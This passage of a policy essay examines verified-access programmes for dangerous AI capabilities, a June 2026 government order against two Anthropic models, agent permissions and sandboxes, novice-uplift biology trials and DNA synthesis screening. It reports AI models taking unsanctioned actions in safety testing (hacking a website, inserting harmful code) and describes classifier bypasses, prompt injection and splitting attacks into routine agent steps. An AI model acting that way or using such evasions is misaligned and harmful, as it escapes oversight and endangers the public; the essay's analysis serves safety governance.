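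For a first version, Wybitul suggests a single restricted level covering advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. Users would need an email address at an institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it, and an existing outside identity-verification company would check both. If the classifier rated an answer as high-risk with high confidence, an unverified user would get a refusal that named the missing credential. The system would let borderline answers through and log them for review.

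Wybitul proposes eventually building the classifier into the model. Training would put knowledge of virology in a small module that the model must switch on to use that knowledge, and an outside program would detect when the module is on. A small separate classifier can fail to understand what a stronger model has written, and this design might solve that problem. But the method had shown promise only in small models, so for now a provider would have to use ordinary classifiers.

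The paper's title is too confident, because credentials show where people work, not what they intend. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and he would have passed any check of where he worked. But an imperfect check can do much better than none. Suppose, for illustration, that 999 penetration testers and one thief ask for the same exploit, and a check passes 95% of testers and 5% of thieves. About 949 testers would get the exploit, and the thief would have a 1 in 20 chance of getting it. A provider would have to measure its own rates.

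### One model under two names

Anthropic used a simple form of verified access when it released one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public got Fable 5, while a small number of partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive work. A maintainer with access to Mythos 5 could therefore get a working exploit that Fable 5 wouldn't produce, even though both use the same weights.

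This arrangement lets a company change what a customer can do without retraining a model. It also means that anyone who completely bypasses Fable 5's safeguards can use the full capability of Mythos 5.

Glasswing started in April 2026 with roughly 50 partners, who used the earlier Mythos Preview. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations. Flaws still have to be fixed once they are found, but this is good evidence that vetted access can provide much of a dangerous model's benefit before the public can use it.

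### Three tiers for security work

Glasswing suited big organisations with important software. For other security professionals, Anthropic had a Cyber Verification Program with a single level of access. In October it opened a version with three levels. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) presents this version as a way for defenders to do work that the public models mostly block. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants, gives the current rules.

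| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who it is for | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Testing firms and in-house teams whose main job is to attack | Teams that test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
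| Open to individuals? | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either can instead provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance.

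Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved penetration tester who asks about biological viruses gets the same treatment as anyone else.

Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, according to a user's post on bubbles.town. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic says its newest restricted model is available to vetted organisations through its verification programmes. OpenAI's similar scheme for security work is called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, OpenAI used it to restrict GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). The writer of that article also describes being blocked by Claude one morning and getting Anthropic's approval that afternoon. OpenAI announced a special access programme for biology in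 2025, when it released GPT-5. Life scientists with a legitimate project, safety oversight and good security would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the model would still not help them make weapons.

### A register that continues after the sale

Anthropic's application form collects much the same information as the register Mill wanted poison sellers to keep, which would record who the buyer was and what the purchase was for. Unlike Mill's shopkeeper, Anthropic judges the answers before approving anyone. The programme is therefore closer to the European rules on explosives precursors, which require sellers to check that a business customer's stated use fits its trade.

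A hosted model's provider can monitor each request, whereas a poison seller can't see how a customer uses the poison. If a user who registered as a hospital's security team starts asking how to break into power stations, the provider can ask why or close the account. Lying on the access form is therefore less useful than lying in a poison register, because the user's later requests have to fit the lie.

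Verified access limits who can use a hosted model to produce new exploits, but the provider can't control what users do with the answers they receive. A user who has obtained a working exploit can copy it, sell it or run it on any computer, even after the provider closes their account.

### Privacy and anonymity

Security researchers in Anthropic's programme give the company their name, their purpose and, by default, a record of everything they ask. The programme requires this data retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse.

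Security researchers have unusually good reasons to dislike identity checks and stored records of their requests. Those requests may describe unpatched flaws, which makes the records worth stealing. Reporting a flaw can also get a researcher into legal trouble. Bret McDanel was convicted after doing so, though prosecutors later asked a court to reverse the conviction. Researchers who prefer to work under a pseudonym must accept the public model's blocks or download an open-weight model.

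Organisations already exempt from data retention can join the programme without having their data retained, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Neither option helps an independent researcher, who probably has the least protection if the data leaks.

Wybitul's suggestion of an outside verifier could reduce the privacy problem. The verifier would know the researcher's name but tell the provider only that the user is a qualified professional, and would reveal the name if a court ordered it. The provider would find it harder to notice one person using several accounts, unless the verifier gave each person a permanent code number. Some loss of privacy seems justified for access to a tool that writes exploits, but it would not be justified for ordinary questions about cell division. How much privacy people lose through verification therefore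 depends heavily on how much the public version blocks.

### Independent and foreign researchers

Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. They can use Claude to check whether a flaw is real, but they have to join or start an organisation to develop exploits with it. Anthropic has a sensible reason for this, since an organisation can carry out background checks, control its staff's computers and answer for what they do. But the rule will turn away some talented people who don't have an employer.

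An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists factors that may lead Anthropic to refuse an applicant, including the legal environment where the organisation works and the risk that someone diverts the capability to another use or compels the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

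A company whose government can order it to share its account can't credibly promise not to. But an honest researcher in such a country can't fix this, and the hospitals there run the same vulnerable software as hospitals elsewhere. A foreign power company that wants Specialized Access also depends on a review involving the US government. The bird flu researchers raised this objection in 2011, when they doubted that an American committee would know which foreign laboratories needed the papers. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

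An organisation that can't get access itself may be able to hire one that has it. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which an approved firm's staff use the model on a customer's systems and deliver a finished report or repaired code, but not the model's raw answers. This lets more organisations benefit from the model without giving them access to it, but only if they can afford to hire a firm.

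### Stolen and resold accounts

Vetting does little good if a criminal later takes over the account. Many programs log in to a hosted model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password, and anyone who copies the key can use the account. For Defense Access, Anthropic makes keys expire within seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment would work for about three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting such keys in this tier and require a login method that a fake website can't capture. Both rules already apply in the higher tiers.

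Resale is harder to prevent because the approved customer takes part in it. Limits on the number of users help, and so does a rule against serving outside customers without separate approval. Beyond that, the provider has to notice when an account's requests no longer resemble the work the provider approved.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 verified users, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of their account to criminals. If the provider closes each stolen account after three days, criminals get about ten accounts a year and about 30 days of use in total. If one of 10,000 licensed copies of the weights leaked instead, they could use the model for as long as they liked. Hosting therefore makes mistakes in vetting much less harmful, though a thief could still do a lot in three days, since Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit overnight.

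### Companies as judges of who is legitimate

In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) worries that firms are becoming gatekeepers for technologies that matter to national security. Companies have technical knowledge that governments lack, but their commercial interests can conflict with the public's.

Anthropic's programme has such a conflict. The company sells Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* reports that the product can run on Mythos 5. Anthropic also decides which other security companies may build products on its restricted models. It has worked with some of them, but it doesn't yet take applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. Anthropic has a good safety reason for this, since it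 would not have vetted those customers. Still, a rejected rival can't easily tell whether Anthropic was protecting the public or its own sales.

Publishing the criteria, as Anthropic does, makes arbitrary decisions easier to spot. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but it would be better if they could appeal to someone outside the company, as Europeans can when they are refused a licence for explosives precursors. Anthropic could also publish approval rates by country and type of applicant, which would show whether small or foreign firms are approved less often than their qualifications suggest.

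Governments don't have a competing product to sell, and they answer to voters and courts. But they can also choose badly, as the events of June 2026 suggest.

### Eighteen days in June

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with the bypass that Amazon's researchers found within days of the models' release. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. In one case, the researchers got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw the model had identified. Reddie reports that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

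What happened next is disputed. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic maintained that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about.

On 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter barring foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but not US citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone within hours because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

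On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, which Bove puts at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained offline, even though it had more safeguards. Anthropic meanwhile trained its new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

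### Whether the bypass added any danger

Anthropic reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so a foreign attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have downloaded it instead.

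Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others supported it. According to O'Brien, the Stanford security expert Alex Stamos told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The comparison with weaker models shows that the results Amazon reported were not dangerous in themselves, but it doesn't rule out that someone could have extended the technique. That was the more serious worry, since Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards. Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. That fear would have been reasonable if the technique had unlocked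 Mythos 5's exploit writing, but Anthropic says it unlocked nothing like that.

Some critics suspected a political motive for the June order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. In August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a related case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Restricting one company's model but not similar ones invites suspicion of a political motive, but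 this remains unproven because neither ruling was about the June order.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce acted under export law, which mostly covers goods, software and technical information that cross a border. When a user in Paris asked Fable 5 a question, the question and the answer crossed a border, but the model's weights did not.

The June letter was an "is informed" letter. Such a letter tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, and it takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had used these letters before, mainly to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

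That breadth doesn't seem to match the rule Commerce cited. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the rule concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce didn't explain how the rule applied to someone like a Canadian programmer, or what military-intelligence use the models made possible. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That law fits better, but it still applies only if there is an export.

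The government's theory for foreigners inside the United States relies on "deemed exports". If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague, the law treats this release of technology as an export to France. The theory therefore depends on whether answering a prompt releases a model in the same way.

Export controls probably don't cover remote use of a hosted model. The Commerce bureau that runs them explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access to it isn't enough. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use. There would have been little need for the bill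 if the controls already covered such use.

The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a program's object code to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The risk of distillation would also justify limits on bulk questioning much better than it would justify banning a lawyer from asking for help with a contract.

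Rozenshtein offers the government a more promising argument, that export rules may already cover some model answers. Help with certain tools for cyberattacks might count as controlled technology, and showing the user the answer would count as releasing it. But this argument would support controls on dangerous answers rather than on the models named in Commerce's letter.

The law is clearest about the weights. A foreign employee of Anthropic who works directly with them probably receives controlled technology, if the government has validly controlled it. But Rozenshtein pointed out that applying the order to these employees might have denied access to some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

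One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It relied on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export and emergency law and broke the rules for making administrative decisions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the models counted as "informational materials", which emergency economic controls may not restrict.

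Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, leaving little for an injunction to block. No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims, so the government could use the same legal theory again.

### Twenty approved customers

On the same day Lutnick restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 20 government-approved customers. OpenAI accepted the restriction as a temporary step but said this sort of government process shouldn't become the long-term default.

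OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's own threshold for dangerous capability. OpenAI was less sure what might happen when people combined Sol with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing the model gradually.

A short trial with 20 customers can be a good way to resolve such uncertainty, because the provider can watch a small group closely and fix problems before millions of people find them. The method of choosing the customers is harder to defend. A security firm that wants Red Team Access can read what evidence Anthropic requires and gather it. A firm that wanted Sol in June had no comparable list, and because OpenAI hadn't named the customers who got in, the firm couldn't find out whether its competitors had the model.

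Private lists also give companies a reason to stay on good terms with officials, whatever the officials intend. Published criteria would reduce this pressure and still let the government test a model first.

### Necessity, fit and proportion

Officials sometimes have to act before they know how serious a danger is. On 12 June they had a credible report about Fable 5, which had been public for three days and had abilities few human hackers could match. Because the model was hosted, they could have lifted a pause as soon as they knew more. All this would have justified asking Anthropic to stop the model from doing security work for a few days while both sides tested the bypass.

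Commerce didn't need to go much further than that. For example, Anthropic could have sent every request involving software to Opus 4.8, which would have annoyed programmers but left Fable 5 available to lawyers, translators and teachers. Restricting Mythos 5 is even harder to justify, because Anthropic had already vetted its users and they had fewer safeguards, so they had no use for a way around Fable 5's classifiers.

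Nationality was also a poor way to pick out dangerous users. The order let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian who drafted legal software, along with some of Anthropic's safety staff. When Lutnick partly relaxed the order in late June, he included the listed organisations' foreign employees, which suggests that even Commerce thought an employer's trustworthiness mattered more than a user's nationality. The order also did not cover GPT-5.5, although that model could produce the results that had prompted the order.

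The order's benefit was therefore small compared with its harm. Taking Fable 5 away did not keep Amazon's reported results from attackers, who could get the same results elsewhere. It could only guard against someone extending the technique, and experts examining the technique should have been able to judge that risk better within days. Meanwhile, the harm kept growing for everyone who had built a business or a defence on the two models. An order lasting two or three days might have been a reasonable precaution, but 18 days was too long without published evidence.

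If Anthropic had already verified every user's nationality, it could have obeyed the order without cutting off Americans, which would have spared most of its US customers. But the order might then have lasted longer, because the people still affected would have been foreigners with little influence in Washington. Identity checks that help a company decide whom to admit can also help a government exclude people, so the law needs to limit the reasons for which a state may use them.

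Both Anthropic and its critics want such limits. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the standards and the process. A good law might let officials order a short pause based on a credible report, then require them to show a judge what the model adds to the danger and apply the same rule to every model with that ability. Under such a law, Commerce would have had to compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 within days, and would have found that it could not restrict one of them.

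## Limiting what a model can act on

The June order controlled who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the danger from a model also depends on what it can operate. A chatbot that describes a weakness in a hospital's network does no damage until somebody acts on the description. If the same model can run code and connect to the network, it can find the weakness, break in and copy the patient records itself.

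### Describing a step and carrying it out

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to delete a company's backups. The chatbot replies with a command, which the person still has to type into the right machine. An agent with access to that machine may write the same command, and the program running the agent then executes it.

A chatbot's user can read a command and decide not to run it, so the argument from intervening agents has some force. An AI agent can run the command itself, so its output can take effect without any further human choice. Users choose the goal but usually leave the steps to the agent. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space hasn't chosen to destroy the backups.

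Sometimes a model takes a harmful action that nobody told it to take. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) mentions findings from the UK's AI Security Institute that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took "unsanctioned" actions during safety testing, hacking a website and trying to put harmful code into software. An agent may also follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or email, a technique called prompt injection.

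Scanlon's later theory gives weight to an audience's interest in information, but a command that goes straight to a machine has no audience. The user has an interest in getting the job done, but people have that interest in using any tool. The court in *Corley* accepted that code can be speech, but it upheld a ban on DVD-unlocking software because the ban targeted what the software did, not what it expressed. So a rule that stops an agent from wiping a disk needs much less justification than one that stops a model from explaining how disks work. But some tool use is still speech. A rule that stops an agent from posting its user's essay on a website, for example, restricts what the user can say.

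### Refusing to explain but agreeing to do

Many safeguards look for dangerous explanations because developers designed them for chatbots. But an agent works mostly in small, ordinary steps, such as opening a file, running a test or changing a line of code. A model may therefore refuse to explain how to break into a server, yet carry out much of the break-in when the user presents it as a series of maintenance tasks. In Anthropic's exploit-writing test, Fable 5's classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag a session, and the model could do a lot of work in that time.

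If the aim is to prevent harm, a provider that blocks explanations of an exploit but lets its agent build one has its priorities backwards. Someone who gets an explanation still needs the skill to use it, while someone who gets a working exploit needs much less. The policy makes it harder for students to learn how exploits work and still gives thieves ones they can use.

It can still make sense for a model to do a task without explaining it if the user ends up with something harmless. For example, a model could remove malware from a computer without explaining how to rebuild the malware. Anthropic's managed services, which can deliver repaired code, work on this principle. A provider should therefore judge what the user will have at the end, whether the model provides it by talking or by acting.

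### Permissions, sandboxes, approvals and logs

Permissions determine which tools an agent can use and how. A company might let its agent read the customer database but not change it, or let a laboratory robot use only the chemicals on a fixed list. The program around the model enforces these limits, so a clever prompt that defeats a trained refusal can't remove them. But the limits also make the agent get stuck more often. If it isn't allowed to install software, it has to stop when a repair needs a missing component. Permissions that look reasonable separately can also be unsafe together. For example, an agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email can leak the records.

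An isolated environment, like the container in which Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, confines the damage from an agent's mistakes. But an agent without internet access can't look up documentation it needs or check that a repair works with a live payment system. Operators often respond by opening a connection to one or two outside services, and each connection gives the agent a possible way out.

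Requiring a person's approval restores a human decision between a model's output and its effect. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and each takes 15 seconds to check. Checking them all would take 100 minutes, and a person who has just approved 390 harmless file edits probably won't read the next one carefully. If the agent needs approval only for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, there might be eight requests a day, which would take two minutes to check. But it is hard to decide in advance which actions are consequential, since a harmful one may look routine.

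Logs record what the agent did and on whose instructions. They help an operator notice a problem, undo what can be undone and find out who was responsible, but they don't directly prevent anything. They reduce privacy somewhat, because the log of an agent that handles email will contain the email. They are useful only if a person or program reads them.

Whoever runs the tool sets all of these controls. They protect a careful company from its agent's errors and from instructions hidden by strangers. A criminal who connects a model to his own computer can grant it every permission and skip the approvals. If he also runs an open-weight model, no provider sees what he is doing, and the only remaining obstacles are in the outside world. How much those obstacles matter in biology depends on what a would-be attacker lacks.

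### Novices with and without AI

Making a virus takes information, practical skill and materials. By early 2025, AI models had become very good at supplying the information. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether this helps beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet, on tasks they could do at a computer. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is an odds ratio.

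The other study took place in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, they worked on tasks that model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, which researchers use to carry genes into cells.

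The participants got goals but no instructions or help from staff. They had to find out what to do and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
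|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, at a computer | 28% | 5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, at a computer | 41% | 10% |
| Growing human cells, in the laboratory | 69% | 55% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. It may have helped with growing cells, where the gap fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and they got further through the other tasks even when they didn't finish.

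In the chat logs, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and chemicals wrong when participants had to assemble DNA, which helps explain why AI didn't do more. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner, but they weren't much more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words.

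### How much the trial can tell us

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Active Site had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have hindered people or helped them enough to raise biosecurity concerns.

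Unlike an attacker, participants in the trial didn't have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and some of their tasks were simpler than the real ones. The models also ran without safety classifiers. In these respects, the trial probably overestimates what a novice could do with a blocked public model. But participants got only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. A more determined user would have got more out of the same models.

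The models are also old now. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI models including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in its last weeks. Anthropic's crop-protection exercise with Mythos 5 suggests that newer models can replace much more expertise. But six teams is a tiny sample, and protecting crops from a disease is a different task from growing a virus. We would learn more from repeating the trial with current models than from another written test.

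The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists. Hong and colleagues think people who already know the field can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, which would be consistent with demonstrations of AI speeding up professional research. An expert who lacks one piece of knowledge may gain far more from a model than a novice who lacks most of the skills, and would be more dangerous even without one.

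The best reading of this evidence is that in mid-2025, information was no longer the main obstacle for novices, but skill still was. The trial didn't test how hard it is to get materials because it supplied them. A little arithmetic suggests why materials matter anyway. Suppose that someone trying to make a dangerous virus has a 50% chance of finding the information, then a 5% chance of having enough skill, then an 80% chance of getting the materials. The overall chance is

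0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 2%

An AI model that guarantees access to the information doubles this to 4%. If controls on materials then cut the last figure from 80% to 10%, the total falls to 0.5%. Even if a better model also tripled the person's skill, the total would be 1.5%, still lower than before AI. The numbers are invented, but a control on materials reduces the total by the same factor whichever model the attacker used and wherever they got it.

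### Screening orders for DNA

DNA and RNA, together called nucleic acids, are chains of units called nucleotides. Companies can build these chains to order from sequences that customers submit online, and machines called benchtop synthesisers now let laboratories make their own. Screening means comparing the ordered sequence with those of dangerous germs and toxins, and checking who the customer is, before making or shipping anything.

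The United States issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government later made screening a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order in 2025 left the rules uncertain. The White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The policy takes effect in stages and will apply fully from October 2027.

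Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. This last rule would block unauthorised jobs whether a person or an AI agent submitted them.

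A researcher who breaks the rules can immediately lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the older system relied mainly on suppliers declaring that they complied. Under the new system, NIST will also test suppliers by posing as attackers.

The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to use approved suppliers, and a terrorist is unlikely to have federal funding. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may screen everyone because it is simpler, but a supplier with only private customers can save money by skipping the checks.

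*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays an article from *Science*, describes other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split an order into pieces too short to screen and buy them from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that machines already in laboratories are exempt, and that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering a whole sequence. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. All three still think screening is worth having.

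Congress could close the funding gap. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require every synthesis company selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and simulated attacks to check that the screening works. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter calling for mandatory screening, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed in June 2026. AI companies have an interest in putting the burden on another industry, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too. Careful manufacturers would benefit from a law that stops less careful rivals from undercutting them.

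The United Kingdom still relied on voluntary guidance in August, when a Bloomberg report in The Star said that ministers were considering new legislation. One option was to amend existing laws to require suppliers to check their customers and report worrying orders. The government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA in the country. This makes it broader than the American policy, but it has no comparable penalties.

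The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would set common screening and reporting rules for certain high-risk products and benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The text published by the Council of the European Union gives "divergent or absent national rules" as a reason for acting. The law firm Arthur Cox reported in June 2026 that full negotiations on the regulation had not begun. EU governments had agreed a position only on a companion directive, which covers genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs (ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*).

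*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign DNA and RNA suppliers may adopt American screening standards to keep selling to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a small supplier that never sells to the United States would not have this incentive.

### What good screening would achieve

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the Active Site trial. Sentinel Bio wants over 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants honest customers to be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily.

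Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders and that each of these catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then has a 72% chance of being refused. If the buyer could try five suppliers independently, the chance that all five would refuse is only about 19% (0.72⁵). This is why reporting matters so much. If suppliers quickly report each refusal to the authorities, there is a 72% chance that the authorities learn about the buyer after the first order, before any dangerous DNA arrives. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from working out which suppliers are lax, since an attacker who knew could order from one of them directly.

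Screening appears to burden honest scientists less than blocking answers does. A virologist who orders a sequence from a dangerous virus may have to prove where she works and wait for a person to review the order, but a student can read about the same virus without proving anything. Screening resembles the European system for explosives precursors and shares its advantage of affecting people only when they try to obtain something they could use.

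Gronvall says screening is only one of many measures and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help in any pandemic, whether or not someone caused it. In October the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to make the country more resilient to biological threats, backed by up to £300 million in public money and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

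### Laboratories that work by remote control

Some laboratories use robots and staff to carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. This helps small companies and academics without their own equipment. But Active Site's novices mostly failed at the bench work, which a remote laboratory does for its customers. If an AI model can write and send the instructions, a customer might need neither the bench skills nor much of the knowledge.

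The American policy applies to suppliers of DNA and DNA synthesisers, so it doesn't by itself require a remote laboratory to check its customers. A laboratory can check them in much the same way as a DNA supplier does, by verifying who the customer is, asking what the experiment is for and having a biologist review risky requests. It can also see the whole experiment, whereas a DNA supplier sees only a sequence. Even when an AI agent places the order, the laboratory should verify the person or institution responsible, because an agent can't be held accountable for what happens to the results. These checks would delay some legitimate work, but a laboratory can approve a regular customer's routine experiments in advance and keep the slower review for unusual ones.

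### Models that design proteins and DNA

Biological design models work with sequences instead of ordinary language. A researcher might use one to design an enzyme or predict how a mutation will change a protein. These models pose a particular problem for screening, which looks for sequences similar to known dangerous ones, because they could produce a sequence that functions like a dangerous one but looks different enough to pass.

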